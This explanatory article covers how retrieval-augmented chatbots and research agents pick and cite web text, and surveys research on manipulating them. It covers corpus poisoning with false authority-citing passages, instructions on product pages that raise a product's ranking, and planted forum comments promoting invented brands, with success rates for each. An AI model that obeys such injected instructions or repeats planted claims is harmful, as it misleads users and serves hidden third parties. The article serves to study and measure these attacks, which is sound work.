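# How retrieval-augmented language models cite and recommend entities from injected web text, and how much text it takes

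## How a language model answers from web pages

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. What it learned stays fixed in its parameters once training ends, so on its own it has no access to yesterday's prices or a company's private files. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches an outside collection before the model writes an answer, picks out passages that fit the question and places them in the model's context, the text the model works from as it writes. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls RAG the default way to adapt a model to knowledge outside its parameters. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity all use some version of RAG when they answer from the web.

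When a language model answers from web pages, strangers can write part of what it reads. A forum comment can end up in the model's context while it answers somebody else's question, and an industry called generative engine optimization (GEO) now sells advice on getting content into such answers. An injected passage is text that someone adds to a source to influence a retrieval-augmented model that reads it. The passage can drop out at any of several stages between being posted and having an effect.

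### From the question to the answer

When someone asks a chatbot a question, most systems write their own search queries rather than searching for the question as typed. Google says Gemini first determines whether a search would improve the answer, then generates and runs one or more queries. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent 651 questions about US home internet to a small ChatGPT model through OpenAI's developer interface. The model wrote about four keyword-style queries per question and kept 43% of the question's words. It added the current year to 23% of its queries and a brand the user had not named to 28%. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the consumer website and found fewer queries, 1.45 per answer in the instant mode of ChatGPT 5.5. None of their 1,600 runs searched for the user's exact wording. A page therefore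 has to match the model's queries, which neither the page's writer nor the user sees.

The queries then go to a search engine or to an index the operator built in advance. To build an index, software splits each document into chunks. The simplest method takes a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, with some overlap between chunks. Tang and colleagues point out that this can split a thought, so that a chunk contains only part of it. Many indexes store an embedding for each chunk, which is a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system computes an embedding for the query too and returns the chunks whose embeddings are closest to it. Older methods that count shared words remain useful for proper names and product codes, so many systems use both approaches and merge the rankings.

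The first search retrieves a broad set of pages, so a second program often reorders them, and a page's position affects whether it is cited. In Chen and Koudas's logs, ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its own list and 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20. Google rankings are a poor guide to which pages ChatGPT sees, since 97% of the pages it retrieved did not appear in Google's top 50 for any of the queries behind the answer.

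A model may receive only part of even a well-ranked page, because context costs money and models use long contexts unevenly. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) compared how the three open-source research agents they tested limit this text. Co-STORM joins the text from all its search results and cuts it to 1,000 words per turn of an internal dialogue, although leftover text can appear in later turns. STORM allows 4,000 words. OmniThink splits pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and passes on the three closest in meaning to each section of its report. OmniThink could therefore keep a sentence at the bottom of a long thread that STORM would cut. Commercial tools add their own filters. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes a version in which the model writes and runs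 code to discard irrelevant results before they enter the context.

The text that remains usually goes into the prompt next to the question, and the model writes an answer. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on generating text with evidence. Among the methods that draw on outside sources, 58% retrieve first and write from what they found, while 18% write first and then look for sources that fit. When the writing comes first, a link shows where a claim is supported, which may not be where the claim came from. Google returns a map with each answer that links parts of the text to particular web pages.

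OpenAI keeps a complete list of the addresses that the model consulted and a shorter list of inline citations for the most relevant ones. A page can therefore shape an answer without being cited in it. But in Chen and Koudas's main dataset, ChatGPT's own searches had returned all 22,315 addresses that it cited.

### Snippets and full pages

A snippet is the short extract that a search engine returns with each result, about 25 words in the setup that Zhang and colleagues used. *Snippet-Driven Supply Chain Discovery with LLMs* (2026) explains that a snippet's text depends on the query. A comment deep in a thread may therefore appear in the page's snippet for one search but not for another.

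Many agents see mostly snippets. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, gave a GPT-5.4 agent 100 hard questions and let it search through three commercial providers in turn. The agent received titles, addresses and snippets, and then either answered, searched again or opened a page. Of the 6,869 usable records of the results it saw, 6,519 held only a snippet and 350 held page text. It tried to open little more than one page per question. The median amount of search-result text per question ranged from 2,704 tokens with Firecrawl to 7,810 with Brave, so 25 words is a typical figure for one kind of search service but not for all of them.

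A full page is much longer than a snippet. Anthropic's companion guide to opening pages, *Web fetch tool*, puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a large documentation page at about 25,000. Developers can set a limit beyond which the tool cuts the text off. Twenty planted words added to a 25-word snippet make up 44% of the text that the model gets from that result, but roughly 1% of an average page, at the usual rate of about three words to four tokens.

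Access sometimes determines whether the model gets a full page or only a snippet. Zhang and colleagues report that Reddit blocks the simple page requests that Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink send, so by default all three work from Reddit snippets. In another arrangement, the main model never receives the page. The browsing tool in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) sends the page and a specific query to a second language model, which answers the query from the page. An injected passage could affect the report only through that answer.

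### Fixed collections, live search and research agents

The simplest RAG systems search a fixed collection, such as a company's manuals or a snapshot of Wikipedia. The operator knows every document in it, few people can add to it, and a question usually triggers one search. Much of the security research concerns this case. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 64 papers on attacks by the point at which the attacker first acts, and in 42 of them the attacker plants content before any retrieval. Such studies generally assume that the attacker can write to the collection. Zhang and colleagues object that this is a large assumption for a curated collection.

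Live web search doesn't rely on that assumption, but nobody can guarantee that it will return a given page. The text it returns may also be out of date. OpenAI lets developers restrict the tool to cached and indexed results, and Anthropic warns that its page-opening tool may return an older stored copy. The model may therefore miss an edit made earlier that day or still read a deleted comment.

Systems also differ in how many searches they run. Microsoft offers developers three modes. The quickest sends the user's question directly to the search tool and answers from the top-ranked sources. In the middle mode, a reasoning model searches, examines the results and searches again if needed. The slowest mode is deep research, in which an agent may open many pages before writing a long report with citations. Tang and colleagues distinguish pipelines from agents by who sets the order of steps.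 The designer of a pipeline fixes the order beforehand, while the model in an agent chooses at run time whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

The figures from Jiang and colleagues give a sense of the scale, though they come from different sets of questions.

| ChatGPT setting | Queries per answer | Main candidate pages | Cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 Instant | 1.45 | 23.5 | 6.5 |
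| 5.4 Thinking | 11.82 | 73.5 | 7.8 |

The thinking mode retrieved about three times as many pages but cited only roughly one more page. More searching gives an injected passage more chances to be retrieved, but the passage then competes with more pages for the few visible links.

A chatbot's search can return different pages each time someone asks the same question. Over 20 runs of one question in ChatGPT 5.5 Instant, 44.5% of the candidate pages came up only once, and 7.7% came up in at least 14 runs. Claims about whether a page "gets into" an answer are therefore about how often it does, and a single screenshot of a chatbot's reply is weak evidence either way.

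### Who can write on the pages

User-generated content is material on pages where ordinary account holders can write, such as forums, wikis and video comments, rather than on pages controlled by a manufacturer or a newspaper's editors. Zhang and colleagues include Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora in this category. They separate open-edit sites such as Wikipedia, where visitors can change existing text, from append-only sites such as Reddit, where visitors can add comments or replies but cannot change what others wrote. Moderators can remove contributions on both kinds of site.

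User-generated pages are a minority of search results, but they can rank high. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) sorted 2,250 search results for questions about 225 products by who controls publication. Commercial pages made up 56.2%, user-generated pages 23.2% and editorial pages 20.6%. However, user-generated pages made up 52.4% of first-ranked results. The sample covers only shopping questions, and the mix might well differ for questions about tax law or chemistry.

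### Exposure, citation, mention and recommendation

Researchers who follow an injected passage through these stages record four events separately. Exposure means the search returned the passage to the system during a run. A citation means the answer linked to or referenced the page containing the passage. A mention means the answer named the entity the passage promotes, and a recommendation means the answer also presented that entity as a good choice.

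Suppose, in the kettle example, that somebody has added a comment praising a made-up brand, Quennby, to a forum thread about limescale, and that the search returns the thread with the comment in it. In one run, the answer explains how to descale a kettle, links to the thread for that advice and suggests two well-known makes. This answer cites the thread without mentioning Quennby. In another run, the answer lists Quennby among several steel kettles and links only to a consumer magazine that has never covered the brand. This is a mention without a citation. If the answer also calls Quennby a sturdy pick for hard water, it recommends the brand. If it instead adds that one forum user praised Quennby and that no test results exist, it mentions the brand without recommending it.

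Both kinds of gap are common with real brands. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) examined 4,493 answers and found that most brands on the cited pages were not named in the answer. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) examined 40 ChatGPT answers that named brands but had no citations. One company appeared in 30 of them and a rival in 28, while the company the study was tracking appeared in none.

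A likely reason is the model prior, the information a model has about an entity before it reads any retrieved page, although those 40 answers cannot prove it. Chen and Koudas provide stronger evidence. Among ChatGPT's mentions of brands not named in the question, 46% had no cited page that named the brand. At equal citation support, the odds of a mention were 5.8 times higher for brands that the model already suggested without searching. The gap also varies by product. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) reports that when a search-based answer names a brand, it also cites the brand's own website in 32–64% of cases on GPT and 3–28% on Gemini, depending on the sector.

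This is why experimenters like invented names. A model has no prior about Quennby, so if the name turns up, the passage almost certainly put it there. Zhang and colleagues, who promoted fictional entities, saw no mentions at all without exposure. The overall mention rate then splits into two factors:

Pr(mention) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(mention | exposure)

The last term is a conditional rate, which counts only the runs in which exposure occurred. If the search returns the thread in 60 of 100 runs and Quennby appears in 24 answers, the overall mention rate is 24% and the conditional rate is 40%. The conditional rate isolates how the model handles the passage, but quoting it alone makes an attack look more effective than it would be in use, because users would encounter Quennby at the overall rate. The equation fails for an established brand, because the model can produce the name without the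 passage.

The outcomes also differ in how they could affect a reader. A citation lends a page credibility; Google advertises citations to developers as a way to build user trust, and OpenAI requires that they appear as prominent, clickable links. That credibility is not always deserved, and *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) does not treat a displayed link as proof that the page supports the text beside it. A recommendation affects behavior more directly, since it can change which kettle someone buys or which supplement they take. Zhang and colleagues cite research finding that people are readily convinced by model output even when it contains falsehoods, but their own experiments measured reports rather than effects on readers, so they don't show how often recommendations change what people do.

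A program can count mentions by searching the answer for a name, but identifying a recommendation requires judging tone and context, and many experiments count only mentions. Since every recommendation of Quennby has to name it, the recommendation rate can't exceed the mention rate and may be well below it.

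## The kinds of injected text that researchers have studied

Researchers have studied three kinds of injected text. The first is web-content pollution, in which someone publishes ordinary-looking opinions or reviews on the open web so that search-based models pick them up. The forum comment praising Quennby is an example. The second is closed-corpus poisoning, in which an attacker adds passages directly to the document collection that a retrieval system searches, usually to make it give a wrong answer to a factual question. The third is text that gives the model instructions, such as a command on a product page to rank that product above its rivals.

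Published success rates for these families can look alike, but they count different events and rest on different assumptions about the attacker.

| | Closed-corpus poisoning | Text with instructions | Web-content pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker writes | The collection that the system searches | Usually the attacker's own web page | Public pages, often user-generated content |
| What the text contains | A false claim presented as fact | Commands to the model | An ordinary opinion or review |
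| What counts as success | One chosen wrong answer | A higher place in the answer, or more frequent recommendation | A mention or a recommendation |
| What experiments usually assume | Write access, and advance knowledge of the question | The page reaches the model | An account on the site, and a topic people ask about |

The families overlap at the edges. An attack called HijackRAG, for example, plants instructions in a closed collection.

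### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) described the attack that later papers on closed-corpus poisoning use as a baseline. The attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, then adds a few passages to the collection. In the stricter version of the test, the attacker cannot read the collection or query either the model or the retriever, the program that finds matching passages.

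An injected passage has to meet two conditions. Under the retrieval condition, it is among the *k* passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's, where *k* is the number of passages that the system hands to the model. Under the generation condition, the model gives the attacker's answer when the injected passage is the only text it has. With Q for the question, R for the wrong answer, D for the collection and P for the passage:

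Retrieval: P ∈ top-k(Q, D ∪ {P})

Generation: LLM(Q, P) = R

An injected passage must be retrieved and must give the model an answer to adopt, and these conditions can conflict. A passage that only restates the question is very easy to retrieve but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts, one for each condition.

Their comparisons show that neither condition is enough alone. On Natural Questions, a standard test set with a collection drawn from Wikipedia, text that met only the retrieval condition was retrieved in every search, but the model gave the wrong answer only 3% of the time. Strings of characters optimized only to force the answer were never retrieved, and the model gave the wrong answer 2% of the time. With a plain false statement that had no part devoted to retrieval, the rate was 69%, and it reached 100% on HotpotQA, whose questions require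 facts from more than one article. A statement about the subject of a question already resembles the question, so ordinary writing can largely meet both conditions.

Zou and colleagues tested 100 questions with Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model. On Natural Questions, they achieved a 97% success rate by injecting five passages per question into a collection of 2,681,468 genuine ones. They reached 99% on HotpotQA (5,233,329 passages) and 91% on MS-MARCO (8,841,823 web documents). Across eight models, the success rates on Natural Questions ranged from 88% to 97%.

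The five injected passages were a tiny fraction of the 2.7 million in the collection, but the system gave the model only five passages per question, and about 96% of those came from the attacker. The model usually saw no genuine evidence. When the researchers let the system retrieve more than five passages, it retrieved genuine text as well, and the success rate fell. The share of the model's context that the attacker controls therefore explains the result better than the size of the collection does.

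The attack also succeeded less often when the model ran its own searches. Zou and colleagues tried it on an agent that alternates between reasoning and searching, and it worked on 72% of questions from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS-MARCO. They don't explain the drop, but a likely cause is that the agent writes its own queries, as ChatGPT does, while the attacker had tailored the passages to the original question.

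### From five passages to one

When only one passage is injected, the model also reads several genuine ones that may contradict it. PoisonedRAG performs poorly in this setting. *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) limited PoisonedRAG to one passage per question and measured success rates between 25% and 69%, depending on the model and the test set.

*One Shot Dominance* gives three reasons why a single injected passage tends to fail to change a model's answer. Models favor answers that several retrieved documents repeat, and answers that agree with what they learned in training. A passage that simply repeats the question also reads unnaturally, which makes it less credible. The paper's attack, AuthChain, uses a document that covers every element of the question and the links between them, so that it can compete with the genuine documents. It also attributes the false answer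 to a recognized institution, to counter what the model learned in training. One such document succeeded on 74% to 90% of questions across six models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. The system passed five documents to the model, so up to four of them were genuine.

Chang and colleagues tested the appeal to authority separately. They took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without search and gave models a mix of true and false documents. When half the documents were false, GPT-4o adopted the false answer in 17.9% of cases if those documents only stated it, and in 55.5% if they also cited an authority. With three true documents for every false one, GPT-4o still adopted the false answer in 46.1% of cases when an authority was cited. A model's existing knowledge gives it some protection against false documents, but a cited authority can override that knowledge.

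CorruptRAG also uses a single passage, which describes the correct answer as out of date and the attacker's answer as current. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of it, one that makes the contrast directly and one that a language model has rewritten to sound less mechanical. Their own attack, ToxicRAG, turns the idea into a short narrative in which invented events explain why the old answer no longer holds and several supposed authorities endorse the new one. They ran all the methods with one passage per question on four small Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The ranges below cover those four models.

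| One passage per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, direct | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

These figures warrant more caution than those from the full collections. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages and added 100 injected ones, one per question, so nearly half of the index was false. For HotpotQA, a third of it was false. They also varied the HotpotQA index from 1,000 to 100,000 passages, and ToxicRAG's success rate changed less than direct CorruptRAG's, but each result comes from a single run.

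Single runs are a weak basis for ranking the methods. ToxicRAG had an 88% success rate against Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions in the main experiment, but 71% in a sensitivity test with the same retriever and stated settings. This 17-point gap is larger than any of ToxicRAG's leads over its strongest rival, which ranged from 0 to 11 points. It is safer to conclude from the table that several methods work far better than PoisonedRAG when only one passage is injected.

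The MS-MARCO column is the most informative because injected passages made up only about 1% of that index. The search returned an injected passage for 66% of the questions, and the four models gave the attacker's answer for 61% to 63%. The attack therefore failed mainly at retrieval, since these small models nearly always gave the attacker's answer once they had the passage. The passage did not need to rank first, either. On Natural Questions, an injected passage came first in 90% of searches with PoisonedRAG and only 47% with ToxicRAG, yet ToxicRAG's success rate was about twice as high or more.

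Another line of work uses two passages so that each one looks harmless. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which neither passage states the false answer, and the model reaches it by combining them. With two injected passages among ten retrieved ones, the attack succeeded against Gemini 2.0 Flash on 88.0% of Natural Questions, 90.3% of HotpotQA and 83.3% of MS-MARCO questions. Against the older Llama 2 7B, it succeeded on only 46% of Natural Questions. *InceptionRAG* concludes that stronger reasoning makes a model easier to mislead in this way, which is plausible, although the two models also differ in age and training.

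Much of InceptionRAG's success comes from trial and error against the target system. The attacker may send up to 25 queries per question and adjust the passages according to the answers. Without these adjustments, its success rate on MS-MARCO dropped from 83.3% to 22.0%.

### Instructions that change product rankings

The best-known experiments on injected text that contains instructions concern shopping. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, collected manufacturers' pages for eight products in each of 50 categories. For each category, they gave a model all eight pages, asked for a recommendation that covered every product, and recorded the order in which the products appeared. They then took the product with the lowest average rank in each category and added to its page instructions that a second language model had written and revised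 over several rounds.

A product scored 8 points for appearing first and 1 for appearing last. The researchers report how much of the distance to first place the instructions closed:

Gap closed = (score after − score before) / (8 − score before)

On average, the instructions closed 96% of the gap on Llama 3 70B, 83% on GPT-4 Turbo, 76% on Mixtral 8x22 and 58% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They closed 54% of the gap, or almost three places, on Perplexity's Sonar Large Online, which fetched the pages from links the researchers supplied.

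Before any manipulation, GPT-4 Turbo's rankings mostly followed the names of the products, and the content of the pages had little effect. Instructions embedded in the pages still moved the lowest-ranked product up five places on average. A model whose rankings depend little on a page's description of a product may therefore still follow a command on the same page, so results for commands are weak evidence of how persuasive an ordinary review would be.

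Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a commercial search assistant. They made web pages for invented cameras and asked Bing to choose between these and real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended the invented camera in 34.0% of cases when its page was ordinary and in 59.4% when the page contained instructions. It recommended the real cameras in 57.9% of cases. The instructions thus made up for the lack of a known name, at least on the system Microsoft was running then.

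In a test with two invented cameras, Bing became 2.5 times as likely to recommend the one with injected instructions as its rival. Bing had recommended both cameras every time before the manipulation, so the advantage came entirely from Bing dropping the rival from its answers. Nestaas and colleagues also had several sellers use the method at once. Each seller got more recommendations by using it than by not using it, but they all got fewer than if nobody had used it. Claude 3 Opus, accessed through Perplexity, often declined to recommend anything when it read several pages with such instructions.

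The models in these tests are long out of date. The researchers told the affected companies about the results in March 2024, and Microsoft said it was building further protections. Newer measurements of embedded instructions come from comparisons in the closed-corpus papers, where the task is to answer factual questions. *One Shot Dominance* reports success rates for HijackRAG, with one document, from 18% on Llama 3 70B to 77% on GPT-4. *InceptionRAG* tests Gemini 2.0 Flash with two injected texts among ten, and reports rates of 41% to 49% for HijackRAG and 38% to 80% for a simpler instruction attack. Embedded instructions therefore still changed answers on a later model, but these figures do not update the ones for product rankings.

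Text can also promote a product without giving the model a command. Nestaas and colleagues found that explicit instructions worked best on search assistants, but in some cases addressing the model and praising the product was enough. Web-content pollution uses praise addressed to nobody in particular, so a filter that looks for hidden commands would not detect it.

### Why factual success rates do not carry over to recommendations

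The experiments don't show that injected text works at least as well on recommendations as on factual questions, though it might seem easier to get a model to recommend a particular kettle brand than to give a false answer about history. Zou and colleagues chose questions with one specific answer because success is easy to measure on them, and Chang and colleagues list open-ended questions among the cases they have yet to explore.

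The two tasks start from different baselines. In Zou and colleagues' tests, systems gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer only 2% to 6% of the time when the injected texts contained no claim, so the injected passages account for nearly all of the 97%. With recommendations, several answers are acceptable and a product can appear without any manipulation. Bing recommended the invented camera 34.0% of the time from an ordinary page and 59.4% of the time with the instructions added. The instructions therefore had an effect of 25.4 percentage points, and treating the full 59.4% as their effect would more than double it. In the contest between two invented cameras, the promoted product was already recommended every time before the attack, so its recommendation rate could not show any gain from the attack.

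The injected passage also faces different obstacles in the factual and recommendation tasks. A false answer must displace a true one that both the genuine passages and the model's prior may support. Praise for Quennby may meet no contradiction, because no page on the web says it is the wrong kettle. But Quennby must compete with every other kettle on the retrieved pages and with the brands the model already tends to recommend, and an answer has room for only a few names. The recommendation task could be easier or harder than the factual one, and only experiments on recommendations can show which.

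The scoring method is also poorly suited to shopping questions. Zou and colleagues, like Chang and colleagues, count an attack as successful when the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the model's text. This is a reasonable shortcut for factual questions. When Zou and colleagues checked GPT-4's answers by hand, the success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. For a shopping question, the same method would count any mention of the attacker's product as a success, even if the model didn't recommend it.

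### How realistic the access assumptions are

Closed-corpus poisoning is the most demanding for the attacker, who needs write access to the corpus. Zou and colleagues defend this assumption by citing an estimate that a malicious editor could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents and by noting that an insider could add files to a company's collection. Both are realistic, but in their own Wikipedia experiment they split a 2018 copy of the encyclopedia into 21 million passages and inserted the false ones themselves. Their success rates of 94% to 100% therefore do not account for the possibility that Wikipedia's editors would have removed the text first. Lu and colleagues do not address write access.

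These attackers also know the question in advance, though the newer attacks don't depend much on its exact wording. When Chang and colleagues paraphrased the questions, AuthChain's success rate never changed by more than six points. Earlier conversation, which an attacker can't control, mattered more. After three rounds of related dialogue, AuthChain's success rate against GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 74% to 54% on MS-MARCO, perhaps because the dialogue contained support for the correct answer.

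Any seller can edit its own product page, so write access is hardly an obstacle to injecting instructions. It is more doubtful that the model will read the page. Pfrommer and colleagues put the pages into the model's context or supplied the links. Nestaas and colleagues told Bing to search their own website. They acknowledge that real users are unlikely to phrase a request that way, although the manipulation also worked with more general queries. The rates published in both studies are therefore close to success rates for cases where the model has already read the page. Nestaas and colleagues rely on ordinary search engine optimization to get the page retrieved, but ranking well on Google may not help much with a system like ChatGPT, which mostly retrieves pages from outside Google's top results.

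Web-content pollution requires the least of an attacker. The attacker needs an account on a site that search engines already rank well, but does not need to target a particular question, because the aim is to affect the answers to whatever people later ask about a topic. Xu and colleagues separate attacks on known questions from attacks with broader targets. They place 31 of the 64 attack papers in their survey in the broader group, though it also includes attempts to extract private data. An attacker who does not know the questions cannot match a passage to their wording in advance, and on a public site the passage has to get past moderators and stay visible as newer comments appear. Experiments on web-content pollution therefore have to measure how often the passage reaches the model as well as how the model uses it.

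## One injected sentence followed through three research agents

Zhang and colleagues measured both steps in a single experiment, posted in May 2026. They gave 176 questions to three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, and added a promotional sentence of about 13 words to one user-generated page per topic. For each run they recorded exposure, citation and any mention of the invented product or service that the sentence promoted. Its name appeared in 22% to 37% of reports, depending on the agent.

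### The questions and the simulated edit

The researchers started from 230 seed questions, chosen because searches on them tend to return user-generated content and because a false answer could do harm. A language model wrote ten rephrasings of each. To save money, the final test used only 16 seeds and their rephrasings, grouped into 11 topics. The topics include cancelling Comcast internet service, finding an alternative to AAA roadside assistance in Minneapolis, brunch in Detroit, dating apps for divorced men over 50, and which cryptocurrency to buy. The results therefore apply to questions where people look for other people's opinions. They would probably be lower for questions that official sources answer well.

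All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The same model wrote the promotional text, using a fictional name for each topic, such as BananaCoin for cryptocurrency and CancelEase for Comcast. It wrote the text with access to 80% of the topic's test questions. A real attacker wouldn't have the exact questions, though rephrasings of "how to cancel Xfinity internet" aren't hard to guess.

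To avoid posting anything on the live web, Zhang and colleagues built a simulation called GeoStorm, which sits between the agent and its search service. The agent sends real queries and gets real Google results. If the target page is among them, GeoStorm adds the sentence to the end of that page's snippet before the agent reads it. Otherwise nothing changes, so exposure depends on the live search results and the experimenters cannot force it.

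The simulation favors the attacker in one respect, because GeoStorm puts the injected sentence in the snippet every time. Real snippets vary with the query, so a real search could return a forum thread without showing any of the planted comment. Zhang and colleagues call it conservative to place the sentence at the end of the text. That makes sense for a long page, which an agent might cut short, but a snippet of about 25 words is rarely long enough to be cut. The exposure rates below are best read as rates for a comment that the search engine always shows.

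Without the injected sentence, Co-STORM's report on one cryptocurrency question covered Bitcoin, Ethereum and a few other established coins. With the 15-word sentence added to the snippet of a Medium blog post, the report also described BananaCoin as an emerging option for managing inflation and cited the post for that claim. The rest of that paragraph made ordinary remarks about real coins and cited ordinary sources.

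### How much the agents rely on user-generated pages

Before adding any text, the researchers ran all 176 questions through the three agents and two commercial products, OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research. For the commercial products, they could see only the URLs the reports cited.

| System | Addresses retrieved per question | User-generated share of retrieved addresses | User-generated share of cited addresses |
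|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 12.5 | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| STORM | 28.4 | 18.7% | 18.6% |
| OmniThink | 5.9 | 23.4% | 18.9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | not visible | not visible | 12.1% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | not visible | not visible | 0.4% |

In STORM and Co-STORM, user-generated pages made up the same share of citations as of retrieved addresses, so neither agent seems less likely to cite a forum thread it has retrieved than a newspaper article. Reddit supplied 54% to 71% of the user-generated addresses that the three agents retrieved. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, a news article from June 2026, somewhat overstated user-generated sites' share of all citations, putting it at nearly a quarter. The share was at most 18.9% in any system, although user-generated pages did make up close to a quarter of the addresses OmniThink retrieved.

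The two commercial products cited user-generated pages at very different rates. These pages accounted for 623 of the 5,157 citations in Gemini's reports and three of the 748 in OpenAI's. Two of OpenAI's three were to Medium and one was to Wikipedia. Its other citations were to established media, government sites and official product pages. Zhang and colleagues think OpenAI probably filters sources by quality. An agent may read pages that it never cites, so OpenAI's agent may have read more user-generated pages than it cited.

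A large share of user-generated pages is more useful to an attacker if the same pages come up for several questions, so the researchers counted recurring pages, meaning user-generated pages that came up for at least two questions in the same topic. They found 54 in Co-STORM's runs, 163 in STORM's and 40 in OmniThink's. Within a topic, a single page came up for as many as 48% of the questions. Gemini cited one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity, Comcast's internet service, in 19 reports. OpenAI's reports had no recurring user-generated citations.

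The number of recurring pages depends heavily on the topic. STORM found 48 about cancelling Comcast and 36 about cancelling Amazon Prime, but only three about cryptocurrency and one about weight-loss supplements. People complain about Comcast at length on forums, and those threads are relevant to almost any wording of the question.

The agents also share some of these pages, since they all search Google through the same service. Zhang and colleagues measure the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of pages two agents have in common by the number that either of them found. The index is only 0.20 for Co-STORM and STORM, partly because STORM has three times as many recurring pages, which would keep it low however many pages they shared. Of Co-STORM's 54 recurring pages, 37 also recurred in STORM, so one comment could plausibly reach both agents.

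### How each agent selects text

A snippet that comes back from the search still has to get into the report, and the three agents handle it in different ways.

*Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes STORM, a system that writes articles in the style of Wikipedia. STORM looks at how Wikipedia articles on related topics are organized and draws up several perspectives from them. For a question about kettles, these might be the perspectives of an engineer and of a shopper on a budget. For each perspective, the language model simulates a conversation between a writer who asks questions and an expert who turns each question into search queries and answers it from the results. STORM then drafts an outline. For each section, it picks the stored sources whose embeddings are closest to the section's headings,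 and the model writes the section from those sources.

In the runs by Zhang and colleagues, STORM used three perspectives with three turns each. The repeated searches give the target page many chances to come up, which is consistent with STORM's 76.2% exposure rate, the highest of the three agents. The sentence can still be left out when the expert writes an answer or when the model writes the section. The 4,000-word limit on retrieved text is rarely a problem for text as short as a snippet.

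The original STORM, by Shao and colleagues, filtered search results with rules based on Wikipedia's guideline on reliable sources, to exclude untrustworthy sites. Zhang and colleagues do not mention this filter, and 18.7% of the addresses their copy of STORM retrieved led to user-generated content, so the filter was either off or let Reddit through. A version of STORM that excluded forums would have had much lower exposure.

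Co-STORM turns the conversation into a round table that a user can join. Jiang, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Into the Unknown Unknowns*, gave it three simulated experts who take turns asking and answering. To answer, an expert writes a search query, reads the results and replies with citations. When the experts have only been answering for a while, a simulated moderator asks a question to move the discussion on. The moderator bases it on text that the searches returned but no expert cited, and ranks this text by a score:

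score = cos(i, t)^α × (1 − cos(i, q))^(1 − α)

Here i is the embedding of the piece of text, t the embedding of the overall topic and q the embedding of the question behind the search. The cosine is close to 1 when two texts have similar meanings, and α, which the designers set to 0.5, balances the two parts. Text scores well if it is relevant to the topic but doesn't answer the question that led to it. Praise for Quennby found in a search about limescale might score well, so an injected sentence that the experts pass over can still be picked up later. Co-STORM builds a knowledge base from the material its experts cite, arranges it as a tree of concepts and writes the report from it.

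*OmniThink* (Xi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) builds a tree of information instead of holding conversations. It searches for the topic, splits what it finds into subtopics, searches for each of those, and repeats the process. After each round, the model condenses the retrieved text into a pool of concepts, which guides the next searches and later the outline. For each section of the report, the software selects the stored text closest in meaning to the section's headings.

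The version of OmniThink that Zhang and colleagues tested stops at a depth of two. Each section of the report uses only three of the retrieved snippets, so an injected sentence has to be in one of those three to reach the model that writes the report. If it is, it takes a more direct route than in the other two agents, because that model reads the snippet itself and not an expert's paraphrase. OmniThink retrieved the fewest web addresses per question and had the lowest exposure rate, 57.4%.

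### From exposure to mention

The main results are for one target page per topic.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Citation, given exposure | 100.0% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Mention, given exposure | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Citation, all runs | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Mention, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

Multiplying the exposure rate by the conditional mention rate gives the overall mention rate:

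Co-STORM: 60.6% × 50.6% = 30.7%

STORM: 76.2% × 48.6% = 37.0%

OmniThink: 57.4% × 37.8% = 21.7%

STORM's product differs from the published 37.1% only because of rounding.

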